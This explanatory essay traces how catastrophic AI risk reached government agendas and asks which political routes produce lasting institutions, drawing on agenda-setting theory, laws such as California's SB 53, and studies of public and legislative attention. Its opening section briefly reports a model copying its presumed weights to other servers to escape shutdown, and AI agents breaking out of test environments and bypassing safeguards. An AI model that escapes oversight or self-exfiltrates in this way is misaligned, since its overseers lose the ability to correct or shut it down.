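# How catastrophic AI risk reached government agendas, and which routes produced lasting institutions

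## What counts as reaching a government's agenda, and what counts as lasting

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass harm, either through misuse, such as making weapons, or through loss of human control over it. The worry about control is nearly as old as the computer, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Governments responded much later. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have all acted on catastrophic AI risk in some form, through summits, testing institutes, executive orders or laws. The issue reached them in different ways. Sometimes advisers raised it with ministers in private, sometimes a leader adopted it and then sought support, and campaigners have pressed it from outside. Political scientists have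 distinguished these paths since the 1970s, but whether the path affects how long the resulting institutions last is much less settled.

### The risk and the technology

Misuse means using an AI system to do harm that would be hard to do without it. Biological weapons are the usual example. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

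Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For example, a system might escape a shutdown by copying itself to servers its developer cannot reach. In a small laboratory version of this, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers when it had the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about full loss of control. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control. A year later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science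 and Trade Committee, pointed to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. An escape that people can still end is the same kind of failure on a smaller scale, but it does not meet the definition of loss of control.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the models that qualify change as the technology advances, the term is awkward to write into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 statute reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires a state department to review that definition every year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a Chinese-led group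 of experts, defines the frontier by capability, without a numerical threshold, and includes specialised models, agents and robots.

Definitions of catastrophe differ too. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The World Internet Conference describes "catastrophic and existential risks" as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival, and puts misuse and crime under a separate heading. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the large-scale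 harm that general-purpose models might cause. A comparison that searched only for the phrase "catastrophic AI risk" could therefore miss governments that are acting on it under another name.

### Two agendas

In political science, an agenda is a set of issues competing for attention. *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (1976) distinguishes two kinds. The public agenda holds the issues that much of the public knows about and thinks government should act on. The formal agenda holds the issues that decision makers have accepted for serious consideration. An issue can be on one without being on the other. A ministry may spend years on a technical danger that few voters have heard of, or do no work on a problem that worries millions.

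A government shows that an issue is on its formal agenda when it spends time or money on it, such as by assigning officials to the problem, introducing a bill, opening a formal inquiry or issuing an order. A minister's passing remark does not put an issue on the formal agenda.

An issue can reach the agenda without producing a policy. California's legislature passed a stricter forerunner of SB 53 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Catastrophic AI risk had plainly reached the state's formal agenda that year but had produced no law. In a draft paper on the United States Congress, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) treat a place on the agenda as an intermediate step that makes a movement's desired outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They suspected, but had not yet found, that social movements win congressional attention more easily than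 changes in policy. This is still a good reason to count attention and laws separately.

### Three routes

Inside access is the route in which officials, or people close to them, raise an issue without first taking it to the public. A chief scientist who briefs the cabinet uses this route, as does an outside researcher whose calls a minister returns. According to the 1976 account, such people consider wider public attention unnecessary and undesirable. They already have the audience they need, and publicity may bring opponents.

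In top-down mobilization, a political leader adopts an issue and then seeks wider support for it. Getting the issue onto the formal agenda is the easy part, since the leader largely controls that agenda. The leader still needs public support because carrying out the policy takes cooperation that a leader cannot command, such as votes in a legislature or the goodwill of companies.

In outside initiation, groups without access to decision makers build public concern until those decision makers must respond. These groups need to get their issue onto the public agenda before they can hope to get it onto the formal one. A focusing event, a sudden and visible event such as an accident, can create much of the public concern they need.

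### Sorting a case

A case's route depends on who first raised the issue, whom they tried to persuade, and whether the public became involved before or after officials acted.

| Route | Who raised it first | Whom they tried to persuade | When the public came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside access | Officials or people close to them | Decision makers | After officials acted, or never |
| Top-down mobilization | A political leader | The public, and others whose support the policy needed | After the leader adopted the issue |
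| Outside initiation | Groups without access | The public | Before officials acted |

"First" here means the first to press a particular government to act. If it meant the first to think of the danger, every case would begin with Turing. A focusing event, such as an accident, does not count as an initiator, because only people and organizations can press a government to act. What matters is who used the event and what they asked for.

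Campaigners also publicize their work and leaders announce their decisions, but a private briefing may leave no trace until someone writes a memoir. Cases of inside access are therefore easy to misread as top-down mobilization, because outsiders see the leader's speech first. The reliability of a finding that a leader came first depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for an adviser who prompted the leader.

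Most cases involve more than one route. For example, an adviser might persuade a prime minister to create an agency, which campaign groups then defend against cuts for five years. A single label would credit the adviser with the campaigners' work, or the reverse, because inside access started the issue and outside pressure sustained it. The route that started an issue should therefore be recorded separately from the one that sustained it, with the date of any change.

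### The durability test

An institution may be a new body or a standing duty that a law places on an existing one. Many of the new bodies are AI safety institutes, a term used here for government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks, whatever they are now called. Five questions apply to all of them.

The first test of whether an institution will last is its legal basis, meaning what created it and who can end it. A statute is a strong basis, because only another vote of the legislature can repeal it. An executive order or a ministerial decision is a weak one, because the next person in the post can withdraw it alone. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, on the website that hosts its directors' letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). A voluntary pledge is weaker still, such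 as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and leading AI companies made in 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) treats that pledge as a step towards self-regulation.

Legal powers affect whether an institution lasts, because a testing body that depends on companies' invitations can lose its function if they stop inviting it, even if no one abolishes it. SB 53 creates strong powers. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it backs these duties with civil penalties. The British institute is weak by this measure, despite its expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to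 make companies share their models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

The next test is funding. An institution's position is strong if the legislature votes funds to it by name or a law entitles it to collect fees. Its position is weak if it depends on a share of its parent department's general budget, because a minister can then shrink it in an ordinary spending round and few outsiders will notice.

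Another test is whether an institution survives a change of leadership, ideally a change of governing party. It passes if the new government keeps it running, and fails if that government closes it or leaves it without staff. Many AI institutions have not yet been tested. SB 53, for example, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has had less than a year to face any challenge. Untested institutions should not be classed as weak, since they may prove very durable.

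The last question is whether the institution still works on the original risk. Mission change means that an institution survives but takes on a different task, as when an office that once tested models for weapons risks now helps firms adopt AI. An institution's name can be misleading, because a government can drop the word "safety" from the title without changing the laboratory's work, or keep the title and reassign the scientists.

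Legal basis, powers and budget describe how an institution was set up, while survival and mission describe what has happened to it since. The five answers do not add up to a score, because an institution with a weak legal basis, few powers and a small budget can still survive, and one that is strong in all three can be inactive.

### An invented case

Suppose a science adviser persuades a president to sign an order creating an Office for Advanced AI Risk. The office has forty staff and is funded from the industry ministry's general budget. Companies let it test their models by agreement. The president gives several speeches supporting it. Three years later, the other party wins the election and renames it the Office for AI Security and Growth.

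Inside access started the issue here, and top-down mobilization sustained it, at least until the election. On the durability test, the office is weak on legal basis, powers and budget. It has nonetheless survived a change of governing party, which many better-founded bodies have never had to do. The renaming does not show whether its mission has changed. If thirty of the forty staff still test models for weapons risks and loss of control, the original work continues. If thirty of them now advise exporters, the mission has changed and the office should not count as a survivor.

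Surviving one change of president does not show that the office will survive the next election. The new president chose to keep it and could still close it with a signature.

### Route or legal form?

Routes often come with particular legal forms, which is the main obstacle to learning how a route affects whether an institution lasts. Leaders can act by order and are often in a hurry. Campaigners can't issue orders, so they tend to ask legislatures for laws. If laws outlast orders, institutions that campaigners won will outlast those that leaders founded, even if the route itself has no effect.

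An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that 90 per cent of bodies with a statute survive ten years and 50 per cent of bodies without one do, regardless of who first raised the issue. If 100 bodies began with campaigns and 80 of them were statutory, 72 + 10 = 82 would survive. If another 100 began with leaders and 20 of them were statutory, 18 + 40 = 58 would survive. The gap is 24 percentage points, even though the route makes no difference among bodies with the same legal form.

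The route can still matter even if institutions with the same legal form last equally long whichever route produced them. If campaigning causes governments to choose statutes, then it produces lasting institutions through those statutes. Someone deciding whether to brief a minister or organise a march needs to know the total effect of campaigning, while someone who already has access to a minister and is choosing between an order and a bill needs to know the effect of legal form alone. The campaigning, the law and the agency's survival may also share a cause. A frightening accident, for example, can bring out campaigners, push a law through and keep the resulting agency funded for decades.

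Comparisons within one legal form or one country help. The United States has both the White House's voluntary commitment and statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. However, states and the federal government differ in much besides legal form. The short record is a harder problem. The British institute dates only from November 2023, so evidence on survival over decades has to come from the agencies that governments built for earlier technologies.

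The main steps in the four governments up to December 2026 are these:

- 30 October 2023, United States: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023, United Kingdom: the government hosts the Bletchley Park summit and sets up its AI institute.
- July 2024, China: the Communist Party's Central Committee calls for an AI safety oversight system.
- 1 August 2024, European Union: the AI Act enters into force.
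- 20 January 2025, United States: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- 2 August 2025, European Union: the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025, United States: California enacts SB 53; New York and Illinois also pass frontier AI laws by October 2026.
- October 2026, United Kingdom: ministers announce the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

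## What theories of agenda-setting predict for each route

Most theories of agenda-setting explain only how an issue reaches a government. Theories of policy feedback explain why a law holds or decays once it has passed. Neither was developed to explain whether the way an issue arrived affects how long the resulting institution lasts. Together they suggest an answer for each route, though they contradict each other in several places.

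### Four stages and four audiences

In *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process*, Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross described four stages that an issue goes through on each route. At initiation, someone voices a grievance or makes a proposal, usually in general terms. Specification turns it into definite demands. Expansion brings in people who were not involved before, and at entrance the issue reaches the agenda its sponsors were aiming for. The stages need not occur in this order. A group may try for entrance early, though it seldom succeeds before widening its support.

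| Stage | Inside access | Top-down mobilization | Outside initiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Officials, or a group close to them, make a proposal | A leader announces a programme that is already on the formal agenda | A group outside government voices a grievance |
| Specification | The same people work out the details | The leader explains what the programme requires of the public | The group settles on demands, often after disagreement |
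| Expansion | To a few allies who can help persuade decision makers | To everyone whose cooperation the programme needs | To new groups, until decision makers feel the pressure |
| Entrance | Onto the formal agenda | Onto the public agenda | Onto the formal agenda |

An issue can spread to four audiences. Identification groups see the sponsors' cause as their own. Attention groups care about a few subjects and act when an issue touches one of them. The attentive public follows public affairs broadly. The general public joins last, and usually only if somebody has made the issue simple or dramatic. For loss of control over AI, these audiences might be researchers who already fear it, organisations working on biological weapons, regular readers of political news, and everyone else.

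People with inside access expand their issue only to identification and attention groups. Cobb, Ross and Ross expected insiders' proposals to go through with the fewest changes, because few people are in a position to demand any. But an opponent who is losing in private has good reason to go public. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that power depends above all on who controls how many people join a conflict, and the sponsors of a quiet proposal have no wider following ready to back them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Agenda Setting in the Policy Process* adds that more attention usually brings more negative attention, which is another reason to avoid publicity.

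Groups without access to policymakers have to expand their issue to other groups to get a hearing, and each new ally brings its own priorities. A stronger organisation can take the issue over. For example, if a small group that campaigns about loss of control joins forces with child-safety charities, which have far more members, the resulting law may deal with teenagers and chatbots instead of loss of control, even though the small group helped get AI onto the formal agenda.

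A leader's programme can fail when the people who must carry it out do not take it up. Cobb, Ross and Ross drew on Tanzania under Julius Nyerere, where the policy of socialism and self-reliance depended on villagers' actions, and on family planning campaigns in India and Pakistan. Enthusiasm among national leaders may not be enough, since local authorities may still have to put the issue on their own agendas.

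Cobb, Ross and Ross also expected outside initiation to be most common in relatively egalitarian societies and mobilization in hierarchical ones, especially where a wide gap separates leaders from followers. They expected inside access to be most common where a few people hold most of the wealth and status. These are expected tendencies, and one country can fit several. The United States has competitive elections and a small number of very rich AI companies, so all three routes are plausible there. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang later devised a separate set of models for China.

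In this theory, success means reaching the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines it as formal adoption, which comes one step later. By either definition, an office that a minister approved in a week and closed within a year would be a success. Even if inside access proves the most successful route in this sense, that would not be evidence that its institutions last.

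### Why governments act when they do

The 1976 model explains who pushes an issue and towards whom. It is less useful for explaining why a government that has ignored a danger for a decade acts on it within a month. John Kingdon addressed that question in a 1984 book. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework, policymaking consists of three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. In the politics stream, elections, public moods and changes of personnel alter what a government is willing to do. Occasionally a policy window opens briefly, and a policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time and reputation in getting a problem or a solution adopted, can join the three streams.

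A policy window favours whoever has a proposal ready. Insiders often do, since preparing proposals is part of their work, but a campaign group that employs lawyers to draft bills can be just as well prepared. A group that has only a grievance may find that the window has closed before it can turn that grievance into a specific proposal.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy in most fields hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. The theory starts from the limits of attention. As Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones explain in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, no government can attend to every issue all the time, so it leaves most of them to policy subsystems, communities of officials and affected groups that make small adjustments away from public view. Pressure for larger change meets friction.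 Some of the friction is cognitive, as when leaders committed to an ideology fail to see a need for change, and some comes from institutional rules and procedures. When attention grows enough to overcome the friction, policy changes very quickly. New participants arrive, the meaning of the issue shifts, and it may pass to a venue, such as a court or another committee, that had not dealt with it before.

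Elections are only one trigger for such bursts. Jones and Baumgartner studied major American laws passed from 1947 to 1998 and found that more than half passed without any change of party. But the theory comes from the United States, which has an unusual number of venues. Campaigners in a unitary state such as the United Kingdom have fewer places to take an issue when a ministry turns them away. The European Union has given campaigners in its member states new venues.

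Accidents and disasters can also break a long period of stability. Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that does or could do harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to officials at almost the same time. This timing matters for the choice of route because insiders normally learn of a danger early and can decide who else hears about it, and a sudden disaster takes that advantage away. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some of which tried to contain the issue while others tried to expand it. Campaigners would probably present a serious AI accident as a warning about the whole technology, and other developers would have reason to call it one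 company's mistake.

The attention an event brings to an issue rarely lasts. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, experts worry about a problem but the public does not. Dramatic events then alarm the public, which also believes that government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who profits from the present arrangements. Interest then declines, and in the last stage the issue gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

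Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, generally those that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting for long. Catastrophic AI risk partly fits this description, since hardly anyone suffers from it now and many people benefit from the technology that creates it. But new models and incidents keep it in the news, so public interest may fade more slowly than it did for the problems Downs had in mind.

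Downs wrote that institutions governments create at the peak of attention "almost always persist" after it fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the 1960s War on Poverty that still existed when he was writing. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) distinguished between maintaining an organisation with the same task, terminating it without a replacement, and replacing it with one or more new bodies that deal with similar problems or clients. They called replacement "succession" and found that it typically follows a burst of new federal organisations. Succession need not change the mission, because the new body may carry on the old work.

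### Why some policies make friends and others unravel

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that policy analysts usually ask only whether a proposal can pass, and should also ask whether it will build a constituency once in force. This matters because, as Schattschneider argued in 1935, new policies create a new politics.

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes several ways in which policies can shape later politics. In the simplest, a policy distributes what Pierson called "spoils", and the recipients organise to keep them. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, American veterans organised to demand still better ones. A policy can also give groups money or access to officials, and it can build specialised skills inside the government that make later measures easier to carry out. The UK's AI Security Institute could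 be an example of this last effect if ministers come to depend on its testers for advice they cannot get elsewhere.

Lock-in is a slower process, in which people arrange their lives or businesses around a policy until reversing it becomes too disruptive. American workers' contributions have paid for current pensions since 1939, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own, and President Reagan could not restructure the system. Britain's public scheme was less mature because Conservative and Labour governments had kept alternating, and Margaret Thatcher's government moved pensions a long way towards private provision. Four conditions favour lock-in: high set-up costs, gains from practice, gains from doing what others do, and a general expectation that the arrangement will stay. A testing regime for AI models could meet some of these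 conditions if developers built their release schedules around it, but would meet none if developers could ignore it.

Policies also provoke organized opposition. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which gave companies with little else in common a reason to act together through bodies such as the Business Roundtable. Pierson conceded that his examples were illustrations and that nobody knew how common such effects were, but he expected them to matter most in fields where interest groups were not yet well established. AI policy was roughly in that state in 2023, which suggests that even weak early measures could have shaped the interest groups that formed later.

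Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) covers a harder class of policy, reforms that serve the general public against the wishes of well-organised interests. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) reports that most of the reforms in the book lost their force after enactment. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer explain why reforms fade. The first reason they give is that the benefits can be too small or too slow to win anyone's loyalty. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total, and no constituency cared enough to defend it.

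A reform is also at risk when its opponents keep the institutions they used before. Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the board that had shielded airlines from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the procedure for passing tax bills unchanged, and the loopholes came back. A narrow vote is another bad sign, though a large majority doesn't guarantee that a reform will last. Congress added prescription drug cover to Medicare by a wide margin in 1988 and repealed it about a year later, after opponents had falsely told all elderly people that they would pay the highest premium. Weak agencies also fare badly. Around 1970 the federal housing department could not effectively fight neighbourhood segregation, even with the support of judges and campaigners, and Patashnik and Zelizer connect this with its lack of autonomy.

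Rules against catastrophic AI risk belong to this harder class. They impose costs on a few organised companies and offer everyone else a benefit nobody can see, the absence of a disaster. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that some such reforms last because they change institutions in ways that favour the common interest, and others because they give service providers an income worth defending. For AI, the providers might be auditors, testing companies and university laboratories with government contracts. On this theory, a safety law that requires outside audits would be more likely to last than one that only requires companies to publish their plans.

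### A prediction for each route

Inside access should produce institutions that survive a change of government but drift away from the risk they were founded to address. Such bodies start with expert staff and few enemies, so a new minister has little reason to spend effort closing them. But they also have few defenders outside government, so the minister can reassign their staff without much protest. The prediction is wrong if, after their first change of leadership, bodies founded through inside access keep to their original work as often as bodies with organised supporters do.

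Institutions created through top-down mobilization should be most at risk when their founder leaves office. Until then, the leader's authority protects them even if they have few other supporters, but a successor from another party may see them mainly as a predecessor's project. Closures should therefore cluster soon after hostile changes of leadership, except among institutions that companies, professions or legislators had already come to rely on. If leader-founded bodies without such backers survived these changes at least as often as other bodies, that would be evidence against the theory.

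Outside initiation should produce institutions that are hard to abolish but comparatively easy to weaken, so they should lose powers or money more often than they close. A public campaign leaves behind organised defenders, but it also alerts the companies that would be regulated, which can keep fighting over amendments, budgets and detailed rules after the public has lost interest. Evidence that these institutions close as often as leader-founded bodies, or that they keep both their powers and their budgets, would count against this prediction.

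All three comparisons need to match statutes with statutes and orders with orders, so that a difference in legal form is not mistaken for an effect of the route.

### Where the theories conflict

The theories conflict most sharply over obscurity. For Baumgartner and Jones, lack of attention keeps policy stable, so an institution that works out of public view should be safe until it attracts attention. On Pierson's and Patashnik's reasoning, the same institution is vulnerable because it has no constituency. The two views can be reconciled if the institution belongs to a subsystem whose members benefit from it, since they will protect it without a public campaign. But in AI the most likely members are the developers, who may protect the institution's existence while steering it towards work that suits them. The institution would then survive with a changed mission, as the prediction for inside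 access implies.

Kingdon and Birkland treat a crisis as an opportunity, whereas Patashnik and Zelizer see a later drawback, because opponents can say that the emergency has passed. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a temporary jobs scheme for young men in the 1930s, lost its justification when the Second World War put them to work. An AI law passed after a frightening incident might face the same argument after ten years without another, even if the law was the reason there had been none.

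Much of the apparent disagreement between Downs, who expected institutions to persist, and Patashnik, who found that most reforms decayed, comes from what they counted. Downs asked whether an organisation still existed and had some effect, while Patashnik asked whether a reform still did what its supporters had intended. An agency can meet Downs's standard for decades but fail Patashnik's, so a list of surviving agencies cannot show which reforms lasted without evidence of what each agency now does.

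## Measured attention: time series, surveys and field experiments

Theories of agenda-setting make claims about who acts first, and researchers can check some of these claims by measuring attention over time. If campaigners brought an issue to a legislature from outside, public attention should rise before legislators' attention. If insiders brought it, officials should be working on the issue while most people still ignore it. Researchers have looked for these patterns in newspapers, parliamentary debates and social media, and have run experiments on legislators and voters. Nearly all of this work concerns AI in general, or its effect on jobs, so it bears on catastrophic AI risk only indirectly.

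The main designs differ in how much they can show about an issue's entry to the agenda.

| Design | What researchers observe | What it can show about entry |
|---|---|---|
| Counts over time | How often each group mentions an issue | Whose attention rises first, though not why |
| Content analysis | Which arguments appear in print or in debate, and who makes them | Who is trying to raise the issue, and in what terms |
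| Field experiment | How officials respond to messages sent at random | Whether a message causes officials to look at the issue |
| Survey experiment | How people respond to messages shown at random | Whether a message makes people readier to demand action |
| Opinion poll | What people answer on a given date | How many people care, and sometimes how the issue ranks against others |

### Who moves first

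In an early test, *Testing models of agenda building*, Rushefsky (1994) counted New York Times articles and congressional hearings on acid rain, climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer, which became the subject of a treaty in 1987. Kingdon's model of separate streams fitted the counts better than a model by Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, which centres on how a conflict spreads to wider publics and was a forerunner of the 1976 account of the three routes.

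This result is plausible, because scientists identified all three problems and Kingdon gives specialists a stream of their own. But counts of articles and hearings in one country are weak evidence of who pushed an issue. Newspapers report hearings, and members of Congress hold hearings on subjects they have read about in newspapers. If both counts rise together, the issue has become prominent, but either side could have started the rise.

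Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to separate leaders from followers with much larger counts. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, include 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff searched each set for keywords that marked one of three framings, which present AI as a source of economic growth (innovation), as a contest with China (competition), or in terms of its social and moral effects (ethics). One message could carry several framings.

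Schiff then totaled the messages by week and estimated how much more one group wrote about AI in weeks when another group was unusually active (one standard deviation above its average). The model allows for trends within each series, since two rising series can look related even if neither affects the other. The p-values in the table give the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

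| Subject of the messages | Extra messages from Congress when the public is unusually active | Extra messages from the public when Congress is unusually active |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 2.4% (p = 0.002) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 1.7% (p = 0.042) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 2.8% (p = 0.161) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 1.4% (p = 0.694) |

The public seems to have led Congress in attention to AI in general and to innovation, and Congress hardly affected public attention. A second model, which included the newspaper and the effect of the previous two weeks, produced similar results, with public attention accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. But members of Congress sent only about 6.7 messages on AI in a normal week, so a rise of 22.4 per cent is one or two more messages.

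On ethics, the framing closest to safety, the estimate of 13.1 per cent is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the public may have had some influence or none. Congress's interest in ethics grew without much help from the people using the hashtag. In three years, the ethics framing went from almost none of Congress's messages about AI to roughly half of them, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Experts talking directly to congressional staff would produce this pattern, and so would a campaign that worked through newspapers or letters instead of Twitter. The share of New York Times articles about AI that touched on ethics rose from about 70 to more than 90 per cent in the same period.

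Schiff warns that the results do not prove causation, because an outside event could have prompted both groups to write in the same week. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are also unlikely to be representative of the public. The ethics framing groups safety with bias, inequality, transparency and human rights, so no series isolates concern about catastrophic risk. The data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, at a time when few politicians were discussing loss of control over AI. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" framing became popular later, along with safety institutes and international summits.

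### Who makes the argument, and in what terms

Germany's early debate on AI shows that an issue can enter several arenas before people agree on what to do about it. Political scientists coded 1,035 statements from two national newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation with interest groups. The statements were made between November 2017 and November 2019, a year either side of the government's national AI strategy. Technology, commerce and education were among the most prominent subjects in all three places, but the proposed remedies differed. Newspapers gave most space to regulation and to action by private bodies, parliament to public investment and to information and education, and the consultation to regulation and to information and education. Over the two years, the newspaper and parliamentary debates showed some signs of becoming more alike.

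A policy entrepreneur with a finished proposal would have had an opening here, but the German data cannot show whether anyone took it. The data also cannot show how much attention catastrophic risk received, because the researchers sorted statements into general policy fields such as health and labour and had no category for it.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, separated long-term from short-term risk. They searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics divided the 74 between them and judged whether risk was part of each piece's main argument. A risk counted as short-term if it concerned a concrete present-day problem, such as biased facial recognition, and as long-term if it concerned hypothetical scenarios or threats to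 humanity's existence. Of the 74 pieces, 31 dealt mainly with short-term risk, 11 with long-term risk and 32 with neither. Opinion pieces about AI became much more frequent after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the growth in pieces about risk was in those about short-term risk.

Academics wrote eight of the eleven pieces on long-term risk, people in industry wrote one, and academics and people in industry wrote the other two together. Politicians, non-governmental organisations and computer scientists wrote none, although computer scientists wrote 13 pieces on short-term risk. All four long-term pieces by mathematicians came from the same author, who therefore wrote more than a third of the eleven.

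In Sweden, a handful of professors brought existential risk to the opinion pages, without a political leader or an organised campaign. This rules out little about the route into government, because opinion pages show only what people chose to say in public, and a professor who writes for newspapers may also have private contact with ministers. Only one person classified each piece, so there is no measure of how often readers would have agreed. The classification's division between short and long term also does not match the definition of catastrophic AI risk, since an article warning that present-day models could help someone make a biological weapon might well count as short-term.

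### What gets a legislator's attention

Counts can suggest that one group follows another, but an experiment can show what causes officials to respond. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They tested whether stories are as effective as expertise at getting policymakers to engage with a technical subject.

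Schiff and Schiff sent six versions of the email at random, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two framings. The content was a story, expert information, or, as the control condition, basic background on the think tank with a link to its website. The framing presented AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics and social effects. The stories covered subjects such as the growing rivalry with China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails went out in late 2021 and invited recipients to a webinar for state legislators that December.

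Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative gains, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded (an invented baseline), a gain of 34 per cent would bring the number to between 13 and 14. The ethical framing did as well as the competitive one, regardless of the legislators' party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did legislators in states with no AI laws yet.

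Engagement here meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar. The experiment involved no bills or votes, and an office that clicks a link may never return to the subject, so it measures a step just before entry to the formal agenda. It is still the best evidence available on direct approaches to decision makers, because random assignment means the difference in clicks comes from the content of the emails.

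The ethical framing was equally successful in the emails to state legislators, whereas in the Twitter data public discussion of ethics had no clear effect on Congress. The two results can both be right, since they concern different legislators and the data are two years apart. The approaches also differed, because a think tank wrote to legislators by name, while anonymous Twitter users talked among themselves. A specialist group may be able to interest officials in a subject even when public discussion of it does not influence them, which would favour inside access for risks that most people do not discuss. Schiff and Schiff did not send an email about loss of control, so it is unknown whether one would have done as well.

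### How much the public worries

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI but differ on how much. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported more concern than excitement in a national poll released on 30 March. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on more than 2,036 interviews, found that both feelings had grown since the organisation's previous poll, concern from 30 to 33 per cent and excitement from 32 to 36 per cent. Changes this small are hard to interpret because sampling error alone can move a poll of this size by a couple of points.

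Questions about control produce higher figures, and the results depend heavily on wording. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August, 85 per cent were concerned about losing human oversight. That figure combines those who were extremely, very and somewhat concerned; the other options were being not at all concerned and not knowing the topic. Only 58 per cent were extremely or very concerned. Losing "human oversight in AI use" is also a broader worry than losing control of an AI system, since it could include a bank letting software refuse loans.

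Some advocates have repeated the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, which would suggest that years of public warnings had backfired. They attribute it to *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI. The foundation's announcement of the results lists no such fall among the key findings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by two of the foundation's staff, cites the same survey among its evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent.

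The survey took place in June 2025, so it could show a fall over two years only when compared with an earlier poll. As the Verasight answers show, counting different responses can shift a result by 27 points without anyone changing their mind. The reported fall is therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion. Steady concern is still a disappointment for campaigners, who had three years of heavy news coverage to build on.

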